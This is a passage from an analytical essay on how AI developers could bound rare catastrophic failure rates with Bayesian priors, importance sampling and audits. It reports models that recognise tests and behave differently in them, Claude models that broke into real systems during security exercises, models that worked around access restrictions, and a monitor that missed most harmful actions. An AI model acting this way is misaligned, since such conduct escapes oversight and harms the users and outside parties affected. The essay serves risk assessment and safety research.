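A reviewer can keep the developer's prior but give it less weight, as the FDA recommends for some trials in children. At full weight, the results from adults would typically satisfy the success criterion on their own and often outweigh the results of the children's trial, so the sponsor can count each adult as a fraction of a patient. If a reviewer counts each of the developer's 290,000 imaginary tasks as half a task, then after the test the probability that the rate is tolerable falls from 95% to 79%. If each counts as a tenth, it falls to 32%. A range like this is more informative than any single figure, although someone still has to decide which discount is reasonable.

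A sceptical prior in a drug trial instead gives little weight to large benefits until the data support them. The FDA thinks this could suit a drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed, but notes that it has not been standard practice. For rare harm, the equivalent prior gives little weight to low failure rates until the data support them.

A prior that looks pessimistic can be easy to satisfy if the reviewer expects unsafe models to fail often. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model fails only once in a million tasks and a 90% chance that it is unsafe. If the reviewer assumes that unsafe models fail once in 1,000 tasks, then 10,000 tasks without a failure raise the 10% to more than 99.9%, because an unsafe model would almost certainly have failed by then. If unsafe models are assumed to fail once in 10,000 tasks, the same result raises it to 23%. If they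 are assumed to fail once in 50,000 tasks, which is twice the limit, it rises to only 12%.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this problem by using the least favourable prior. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed the approach for safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. The assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target." Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence.

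Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers and, before road testing, is 90% sure that it has succeeded. How many miles must its cars drive without a fatality for it to be 95% sure they are at least as safe as human drivers?

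The worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. The favourable 90% sits exactly at the company's target, the highest rate that still meets it. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, where unsafe cars are hardest to tell from safe ones. Odds of 9 to 1 have to become odds of 19 to 1, and each clean mile shifts them slightly:

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

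The rule of three requires 275 million. A company that was only 10% sure of meeting its target would need 476 million, more than if it had used no prior.

In the example of the 10,000 tasks, a developer might be 90% sure that its model fails less than once in 10 million tasks, which is 100 times better than required. It would then need about 75,000 tasks without a failure, rather than 300,000, to reach 95% confidence that the rate is tolerable. The 10,000 tasks it has run would raise its confidence from 90% to 90.9%. The saving depends on a single assumption that outsiders can examine. However, most of the final confidence still comes from that assumption, and the method doesn't help decide whether 90% is right.

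The saving also disappears if failures occur. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43 fatalities and whose operator wants to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while conservative inference requires 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence.

The results for new versions matter to AI developers because they replace their models often. Suppose an earlier version of the car has completed the 69 million miles. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the company is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original did, because the company's strong initial belief concerned only the original. An AI developer that says its new model is "probably no worse" than the last one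 may therefore be claiming much less than it seems to.

Pessimistic assumptions do not guarantee a conservative answer. Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for one question can give over-optimistic answers to another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a similar problem with coarse records. They study software that decides whether a self-driving car should proceed or intervene. The software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records failures but not their kind, even an assessor who tries to use it conservatively may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

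### Getting more from each test

The other way to rely less on the prior is to get more information from the tests. Red-teamers already concentrate on cases likely to go wrong, but this produces a list of failures rather than a failure rate. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

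Importance sampling makes it possible to search for failures and still estimate how often they occur in real use. Testers oversample risky cases, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If a type of case comes up 100 times as often in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the developer knows that serious failures happen only in tasks that involve deleting files, and that these make up 1 in 1,000 tasks. An overall limit of 1 in 100,000 then allows a failure in 1 of every 100 deletion tasks, and by the rule of three about 300 clean deletion tasks are enough to show that the model meets that limit. The developer no longer needs a prior worth 290,000 tasks. But the developer has to be right about where failures happen, because the test doesn't cover the other 99.9% of tasks.

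In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use an automated search to find the inputs most likely to cause failures. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs with ordinary sampling, far more than the 300,000 needed to show only that the rate is below a limit. They tested three small models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be varied, and found that failures clustered. In one juggling problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By repeatedly shifting the sampling towards values that had caused failures, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling.

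The method uses only data from failures, so it has no data until one occurs. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to observe within their budget. Failures could also be too rare for the developer with 10,000 clean tasks to observe within its own budget.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by making an unsafe version of the model. They alter its internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect those answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. On a set of harmful requests, this method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

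The same experiments show why a few harmless answers are weak evidence that a model is safe. Angell and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74%. An accurate estimate for one wording of a request can also be badly wrong for another. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

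If a saving of 10 to 20 times carried over to the developer's problem, the developer would need 15,000 to 30,000 tasks instead of 300,000, which is feasible for a company that has already run 10,000. But the saving may well not carry over. Angell and colleagues tested the method on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, whereas the failure in the example might come after hundreds of steps. The method also needs an automated judge that recognises harm and access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outsiders don't.

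*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders without the weights can use to estimate the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. If one reply in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, five such steps multiply to 1 in 100,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs milder versions of the failure as intermediate steps. For extremely long replies, these are somewhat shorter replies, but it is less clear what they would be for wiping a customer's data.

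The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues needs no actual failures either. They fit a straight line to the probabilities of harm for the ten riskiest queries, on a transformed scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A factor of ten is good accuracy for such a forecast, but an error that large could make a model far above the limit appear to be at it.

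OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic conversations but has less power to detect rare events. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, three times the limit in the example. They suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct the results for the oversampling.

These methods could replace much of the prior with evidence for failures that show up in a single reply and that a judge can recognise. They also require the developer to assume something about where failures cluster, how severity builds up, or what shape the tail has. These assumptions are easier to test than a belief about the failure rate itself, because the developer can check them on failures common enough to count. The developer still has to judge whether they hold for a failure that nobody has seen.

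## Whether test results carry over to real use

Suppose the developer can afford to run all 300,000 tasks, and the model completes every one without a serious failure. We can then conclude, without relying on the developer's prior, that the model probably fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 test tasks. But the risk to people after release depends on the failure rate in real use, and the calculations so far have assumed that the two rates are equal.

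### The assumption

Let θ_test be the chance that the model fails seriously on a task drawn from the test, and θ_use the chance that it does so on a task after release. A calculation with a single θ assumes that

θ_use = θ_test

Test results carry over to real use if test tasks and real tasks are exchangeable. If a shuffled, unlabelled list of outcomes from 10,000 test tasks and 10,000 real ones contained three serious failures, anyone who would bet that the three came from real use doesn't regard the tasks as exchangeable.

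Test results can support a safety claim even if the model's failure rate in testing differs from its rate in real use. If the test is harsher than real use, as red-teaming often is, a result with no failures is still reassuring. If real use is harsher by a known factor, the developer can run a longer test. For example, if the model fails ten times as often in real use, keeping that rate below 1 in 100,000 requires θ_test to be below 1 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3 million tasks without a failure. The FDA describes a similar correction for trials, a "bias parameter" that lets old and new data differ by some amount. The difficult case is when nobody knows the factor.

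### The same problem in drug trials

Trial patients also differ from the patients who take a drug later. Sponsors often exclude people who are frail or have other illnesses, and trial staff make sure participants take their doses. The FDA asks sponsors who want to reuse old data to compare the studies' populations and how they measured outcomes, and to consider how recent the data are and whether standard care has changed. Statisticians can correct for some differences. For example, statisticians planning a trial in children with multiple sclerosis modelled how relapse rates vary with age to make the adult data more relevant. An AI developer could similarly reweight its test results by type of task, if it knew what users would ask for.

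A drug trial's comparison group also helps keep trial conditions from distorting the result. If closer care makes everyone in the trial healthier, both groups benefit, and most of the effect cancels out when the sponsor compares them. A test of how often a model fails usually has no comparison group, so any test condition that prevents failures makes the model look safer.

A drug's chemical action doesn't depend on whether a trial is under way. Patients may take their pills more regularly when they are being studied, or report feeling better because of the attention, but they don't recover in order to get the drug approved. A language model processes the wording of the test along with the task, and its training data may include descriptions of similar tests, so it may behave differently in a test than in real use.

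### Different tasks, determined users and changing systems

Even a model that treated tests and real use alike could fail more often after release because the tasks and tools are different. Such a difference probably explains why OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking was so far off. The problem is worse for agents because a small difference in the tools available early in a long task can change every later step.

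Some users also look for failures. If one wording in a million gets a harmful answer, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker can try variations automatically and publish the one that works. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) notes that malicious actors continually try to get around the company's safeguards. For this kind of harm, θ_use rises as attackers learn and falls as the developer repairs weaknesses, so even a perfect estimate would go out of date.

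The system may change too, or differ from the one the developer thinks it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A risk estimate that assumed working filters would not have applied to the system these contractors were using.

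Finally, every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. Patients in a clinical trial differ from one another, whereas a million conversations may all run on the same weights. Suppose customers give a model 100,000 tasks a day, and it fails on an average of 1 in 100,000. That could mean about one failure a day, or no failures for nearly three years and then a thousand in one day, when a software update or a newly published jailbreak affects every copy. A test on an ordinary day can detect the steady failures but provides almost no information about the sudden ones.

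### Models that recognise a test

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked inside Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for signs that it recognizes when it is being tested. They used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones. They also correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that these evaluations already look artificial to the model.

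In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested the probes on real chats and questions from an honesty test. In every model, the best probe ranked a random chat as more like real use than a random test question over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chats and test questions also differ in style and subject, so the probes may partly be detecting the format.

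The models rarely mentioned being tested. An automated grader found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. But the low rate depends heavily on the grading. The grader used a scale from 0 to 3 and was told to choose the lower category when in doubt. When it rescored the two Olmo models' answers on a scale from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% of the answers from the fully trained versions scored above zero.

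Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the studies that Heidari and colleagues review give mixed evidence that it does. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on the FORTRESS safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take covert actions less often.

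These results may conflict partly because recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in either direction. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model may try to pass the test, or it may comply more readily with harmful requests because they seem to have no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B's compliance rate on FORTRESS was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its boundaries. The average effect across both kinds of remark could be close to zero even if each had a large effect.

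Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in settings that looked like tests. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model 65 points more often. Because the researchers planted this harmless habit, the experiment shows that such a gap can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention a test, but not how common such gaps are.

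*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. With some of these features suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often. This would be expected if recognising tests had been improving its behaviour, although suppressing a feature can have other effects.

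Anthropic left the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios out of the system card for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often said that it was in a test. Anthropic wrote of the suite that "we do not trust it to be representative" (quoted in Willison 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for the same reason.

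### When models treated the real world as a test

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was asked to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released models, and each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

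In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as likely real for only 1% of its actions.

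Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped using the original route to publish the package.

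In this case, the model behaved badly in the real world while describing it as a test. Researchers usually worry instead that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a test when they are uncertain. If so, a developer also has to find out how its model behaves in real situations that look artificial.

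The incidents also show how narrow the earlier tests were. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and none of its security exercises had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

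In another of the incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name. Because the runs shared the same failure, counting them as four independent failures would overstate the evidence they provide.

None of these results gives a failure rate for ordinary use, where most people do not ask the model to attack anything and the safeguards are on. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs that could have had internet access, or 1 in 47,000. The wider search in September covered about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, or 1 in 120 million. The 82% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

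A test can also reach the real world without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

Milder cases have come from Anthropic's internal use as well as its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists four kinds:

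- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a message offering information about a homicide. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and says they had minimal real-world impact. They show that a model can overstep without being told to attack, but we can't tell from a list of known cases how often this happens.

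### Why more clean tests stop helping

Let u be the chance, after the tests, that they were unrepresentative, in the sense that passing them says nothing about real use. Let s be the chance that the model is safe if they were. Then

Pr(safe) = (1 − u) × Pr(safe | representative) + u × s

The probability of safety given representative tests can't exceed 1, so

Pr(safe) ≤ 1 − u × (1 − s)

If there is a 10% chance that the tests were unrepresentative, and the model would then have a 50% chance of being safe, the probability that it is safe is at most 1 − 0.10 × 0.50, or 95%.

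More clean tests of the same kind raise only Pr(safe | representative). The developer with 10,000 clean tasks was 95.0% sure that its failure rate was tolerable. Allowing for unrepresentative tests lowers this to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 90.5%. The probability rises to 94.8% with 300,000 clean tasks and 95.0% with a million, but further clean tasks can't raise it above 95%.

The calculation holds u, the chance that the tests are unrepresentative, at 10%, but clean results can increase it when the model's safety is in doubt. Suppose a critic starts with a 10% chance that the tests are unrepresentative and an even chance that the model is safe. Representative tests would pass every safe model and fail every unsafe one, while unrepresentative tests would pass every model. The chance of a clean result is then 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10, or 55%. After a clean result, the chance that the tests were unrepresentative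 rises to 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%, and the ceiling falls to 91%.

The ceiling also depends on the prior, through s. A developer that was 95% sure of its model before testing would have a ceiling of 99.5% instead of 95%, because it would still have its original belief if the tests proved worthless.

The probability of success rises if the evaluation might be one that any model would pass, even though passing is then weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, the critic gave the model a 62.5% chance of passing the original evaluation and would be 76% sure that it was safe if it passed. Adding a 10% chance that any model would pass raises the probability of success to about 66% and lowers the probability that a model that passes is safe to 72%.

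### How far the 10% can come down

To raise the ceiling, the developer needs a check that could reveal an unrepresentative test. Suppose that it starts with the 10% and the check finds nothing. If the check never raises a false alarm, the result depends on how often it would catch a real problem:

| Chance that the check would catch an unrepresentative test | Remaining chance that the test is unrepresentative | Ceiling on confidence |
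|---|---|---|
| No check | 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 99.5% |

No published work measures these detection rates for catastrophic failures, so a developer that claims a figure from one of the lower rows has to justify it.

The obvious first step is to make tests more realistic, and some improvements take little effort. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that whether models recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated recognition even in capable models. A developer can also measure whether a test still looks like a test to the model. Aranguri does this using the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences about being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, this takes 10 to 100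 times fewer samples than waiting for the model to write such sentences. If the measure cannot distinguish test prompts from a sample of real ones, the developer has decent evidence that recognition doesn't explain the good results.

That evidence covers only situations the developer thought to include, and the harm in a test still can't be real. In Anthropic's new exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it said the environment or the people in it were fake. It was right, so those runs don't show what it would have done in a real environment. Realistic tests might justify the 50% row or better for common tasks, but it is hard to see what would justify even that row for rare catastrophes.

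Examining a model's internals could reveal a difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use that its answers don't show. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked because they had trained the model to behave differently in the first place. If a developer makes the same adjustment to an ordinary model and sees no change, they can't tell whether the model already behaves the same way in both settings or the adjustment missed the relevant mechanism.

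Such adjustments can also fail visibly, as when strong ones made Qwen3-32B return empty answers in Heidari and colleagues' experiments. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that whether a model detects a test, whether it behaves differently and how it responds to such adjustments are only weakly related, although the paper studied the effect on behaviour in depth in only one model.

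Even a perfect check of this kind would address only recognition. If recognition accounts for 4 of the 10 percentage points, and unfamiliar tasks, attackers and system changes account for the other 6, then eliminating recognition leaves 6 / 96, or 6.3%, and the ceiling becomes 96.9%.

Monitoring after release avoids most of these problems because it observes real use. At 100,000 tasks a day, three days of use provide as many tasks as the 300,000-task test. But this evidence comes too late for the release decision, unless the developer starts with a small group of users. Monitoring can also miss failures. If it detects half of all serious failures, the developer needs 600,000 real tasks without an alarm instead of 300,000.

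Monitors, like tests, can consistently miss a kind of failure. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped that run and the two others Anthropic tested, so several layers are much better than one. But if all the monitors miss the same kind of failure, more days without an alarm can raise confidence only to the same limit as more clean tests.

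## Whether a developer's prior can be audited

A developer's confidence that its model rarely fails depends on its beliefs about how often the model fails and how well the tests represent real use, and testing alone cannot settle either. An auditor could check whether the cited evidence supports each belief, whether the developer really holds it, and whether it is accurate. A belief can pass one check and fail another. For example, the investigators who overestimated their trials' chances may well have been sincere, and a prior can follow logically from the cited evidence even when the developer has left out other evidence.

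Outsiders have already tried all three checks on Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined whether the evidence supported this. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the risk could still have been very low.

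*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public statement matched the company's best guess but left out most of its doubt, which is a serious omission for a prior because a prior has to include both.

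METR came closest to checking accuracy in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This still compares one judgement with another, because no catastrophe has occurred that could test them.

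### What the FDA would ask for

The FDA's draft guidance gives a detailed template for auditing a prior. Because it covers analysis priors, its standards suit a release decision better than the standards companies apply to their internal forecasts.

The FDA wants the sponsor to fix the prior before the trial, and to write down its rules for choosing sources before it searches for them. In some cases it sees an advantage in the sponsor deciding how to use old trials before seeing their results. An AI developer can rarely do that, because it already knows how its earlier models behaved. But it can give its prior to an outsider before it starts evaluating the new model, much as OpenAI registered its misbehaviour forecasts before releasing GPT-5.4. Anthropic published its August argument, which drew on experience with earlier models, together with its assessment of the new ones, so readers can't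 tell how confident the company was before it saw the new results.

The sponsor should also describe every source it used and every source it excluded, with reasons. The FDA asks for evidence that might support scepticism, and for the steps the sponsor took to avoid picking only favourable studies. A developer's list would include failed evaluations, incidents during training and near misses in internal use. An auditor would struggle to notice a missing entry, because developers have no public register of internal tests. Sponsors register most of their trials publicly, so a reviewer can ask about a trial whose results never appeared.

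The developer may not know what evidence is missing either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, so preparing for outside review improved the evidence even before METR read it.

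The next request concerns the prior's influence. In the example of the 10,000 clean tasks, the developer's prior contains as much information as about 290,000 tasks, or 97% of the total.

Some statisticians measure a prior's influence by how far it raises the type I error rate. Lee describes simulating studies of a product exactly on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and counting how many succeed. Under the developer's prior, 10,000 clean tasks raise the probability that the failure rate is tolerable to 95%, which counts as a success. A model exactly at the limit has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 clean tasks, while the customary type I error rate is 2.5%. Lowering the rate to 2.5% would require about 369,000 clean tasks.

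The FDA advises against this measure. Its main objection is that a sponsor who borrows evidence of a benefit assumes the evidence is relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the borrowing by supposing there is no benefit. The objection is reasonable when the sponsor and the regulator have already agreed that the old data are relevant. An auditor of an AI developer has made no such agreement and needs to know what would happen if the prior were wrong, so the 90% is worth reporting.

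Finally, the sponsor should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report each result. After 10,000 clean tasks, the probability that the model is tolerable is 95% under the developer's prior and 9.5% under the flat prior. After 300,000, the probabilities are 99.7% and 95%, so the choice of prior makes little difference.

The same exercise is useful for the probability of an incorrect decision, which is Yang and colleagues' term for the chance that a model that has passed is intolerable. This chance is about 5% if 5.5% of all models are intolerable, as the developer believes. It rises to 47% if half of all models are intolerable and the pass rates stay the same.

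### How sure the developer was before the test

The FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices contains a simple check for priors that decide the result in advance. The agency advises sponsors to keep the prior probability of the study's claim (its probability before any new data arrive) below the posterior probability that the study must reach to succeed. Otherwise a favourable prior could mask unfavourable results.

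In the 20-patient trial, the sponsor's prior probability that the drug works was 30%. The sponsor of the trial with 90% power began about 95% sure of a benefit, and would have needed 97.5% to succeed if it had used that prior in its analysis. The AI developer starts at 94.5% and needs 95%, so it passes the check because its prior is half a percentage point below the threshold. This rule is too lenient to be of much use for rare harm.

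An auditor could instead cap how sure the developer may be before testing. With priors of the same form as the developer's, each cap implies a minimum amount of testing:

| Highest prior probability allowed | Clean tasks needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 94.5% | 10,000 |
| 90% | 69,000 |
| 80% | 139,000 |
| 50% | 230,000 |
| No reliance on the prior (flat prior) | 300,000 |

The developer and its critics could then argue about a single number whose consequences are clear. But a cap does not control the rest of the prior. The result also depends on how often the developer expects an unsafe model to fail, as it did with the pessimistic reviewer's prior, so the auditor needs to ask about that too.

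### When the data contradict the prior

Prior-data conflict occurs when the data would be surprising if the prior were right. The developer's prior gives a 3.3% chance of any serious failure in 10,000 tasks, so a single failure would discredit it by the common 5% standard. Under the same prior, the chance of two or more failures is about 1 in 900.

The developer's own calculation would change far less. If the developer applied Bayes' theorem after one failure in 10,000 tasks, it would still be 80% sure that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, although the observed rate was ten times that. After two failures it would be 58% sure, and after three, 35%. Because a prior worth 290,000 tasks changes slowly, the auditor needs a separate rule for deciding when test results conflict with it.

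The FDA asks sponsors to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data at the planning stage. Mixture priors are meant to reduce the effect of these conflicts, but can increase it when harm is rare. Suppose a critic gives the developer's prior a weight of 1% and a flat prior 99%. One failure in 10,000 tasks then raises the weight on the developer's prior to 77%, because the probability of exactly one failure is 3.2% under that prior but only 0.01% under the flat prior, where thousands of failures are expected.

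A simpler remedy is for the developer and the auditor to agree before the test how a serious failure will change the prior. For instance, they could decide that after any such failure, each of the prior's imaginary tasks will count as a tenth of a task. One failure would then reduce the developer's confidence to about 6% rather than to 80%. The tenth is arbitrary, but agreeing on it in advance prevents either side from choosing it to suit the result.

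Finding no conflict is weak evidence that the prior is right, since intolerable models usually pass the test. Even if the true rate were three times the limit, the test would find a conflict only 26% of the time. An auditor who reports "no conflict" should also report such detection rates.

### Why a clean record proves little

A developer that cites past releases to support its prior needs a long run of successes. Suppose a release counts as a success if no serious incident follows within a fixed period. To reject a true success rate of 90% at the 5% level, the developer needs 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. Rejecting a rate of 95% takes 59, and 99% takes 299.

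At six major releases a year, 29 releases would take almost five years. By then the newest models would probably differ so much from the oldest that few people would regard them as exchangeable. Ten successes in a row would be weak evidence of a success rate above 90%, because a developer with a true rate of 90% would achieve that 35% of the time.

A bad record is informative much sooner than a good one. If a developer claims a 99% success rate and two of its first ten releases lead to serious incidents, the claim is hard to maintain, because the chance of two or more incidents would be only 0.4% if it were true.

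A developer can build a track record faster by forecasting common misbehaviour, because each release can test dozens of these forecasts, as OpenAI's releases have. The record can show that a developer is habitually optimistic. It is less useful for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes, which rely on different evidence and perhaps on different experts within the company.

### Can rules draw out sincere beliefs?

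An auditor can read internal forecasts and private drafts, or talk to staff, to find out what a developer really believes. A regulator could also try to encourage honest forecasts with a scoring rule, which converts a forecast and its outcome into a score. The rule is proper if no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe.

The Brier score is proper. Suppose a developer believes that the chance of a serious incident is p but reports q. Its expected score is

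p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The developer's report affects only the last term, which is at its lowest, zero, when q equals p.

For rare events, however, the penalty for lying is tiny. Suppose a regulator charges each developer its Brier score times $1 billion. A developer that believes the chance of an incident is 1% but reports 0.1% raises its expected charge by 0.009² × $1 billion, or $81,000. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. At the same rate, the lie would raise the expected charge by about $14 million, but an earlier release could easily be worth more.

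Larger charges would not solve every problem. If the regulator uses the forecast to decide whether to allow the release, the developer gains from a low forecast regardless of how it is later scored. If the regulator blocks the release, there is no outcome to score the forecast against. An incident may also come to light years later, or be impossible to trace to one model.

Liability gives a developer a reason to account for risk even if it never states a forecast. If it must pay for the harm its model causes, a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss costs it $100 million in expectation. But a company can't pay more than it has, so one with $100 billion in assets would bear at most a tenth of the loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Compulsory insurance could help because the insurer would have to estimate the risk itself, though it would have no more past catastrophes to learn from than the developer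 has.

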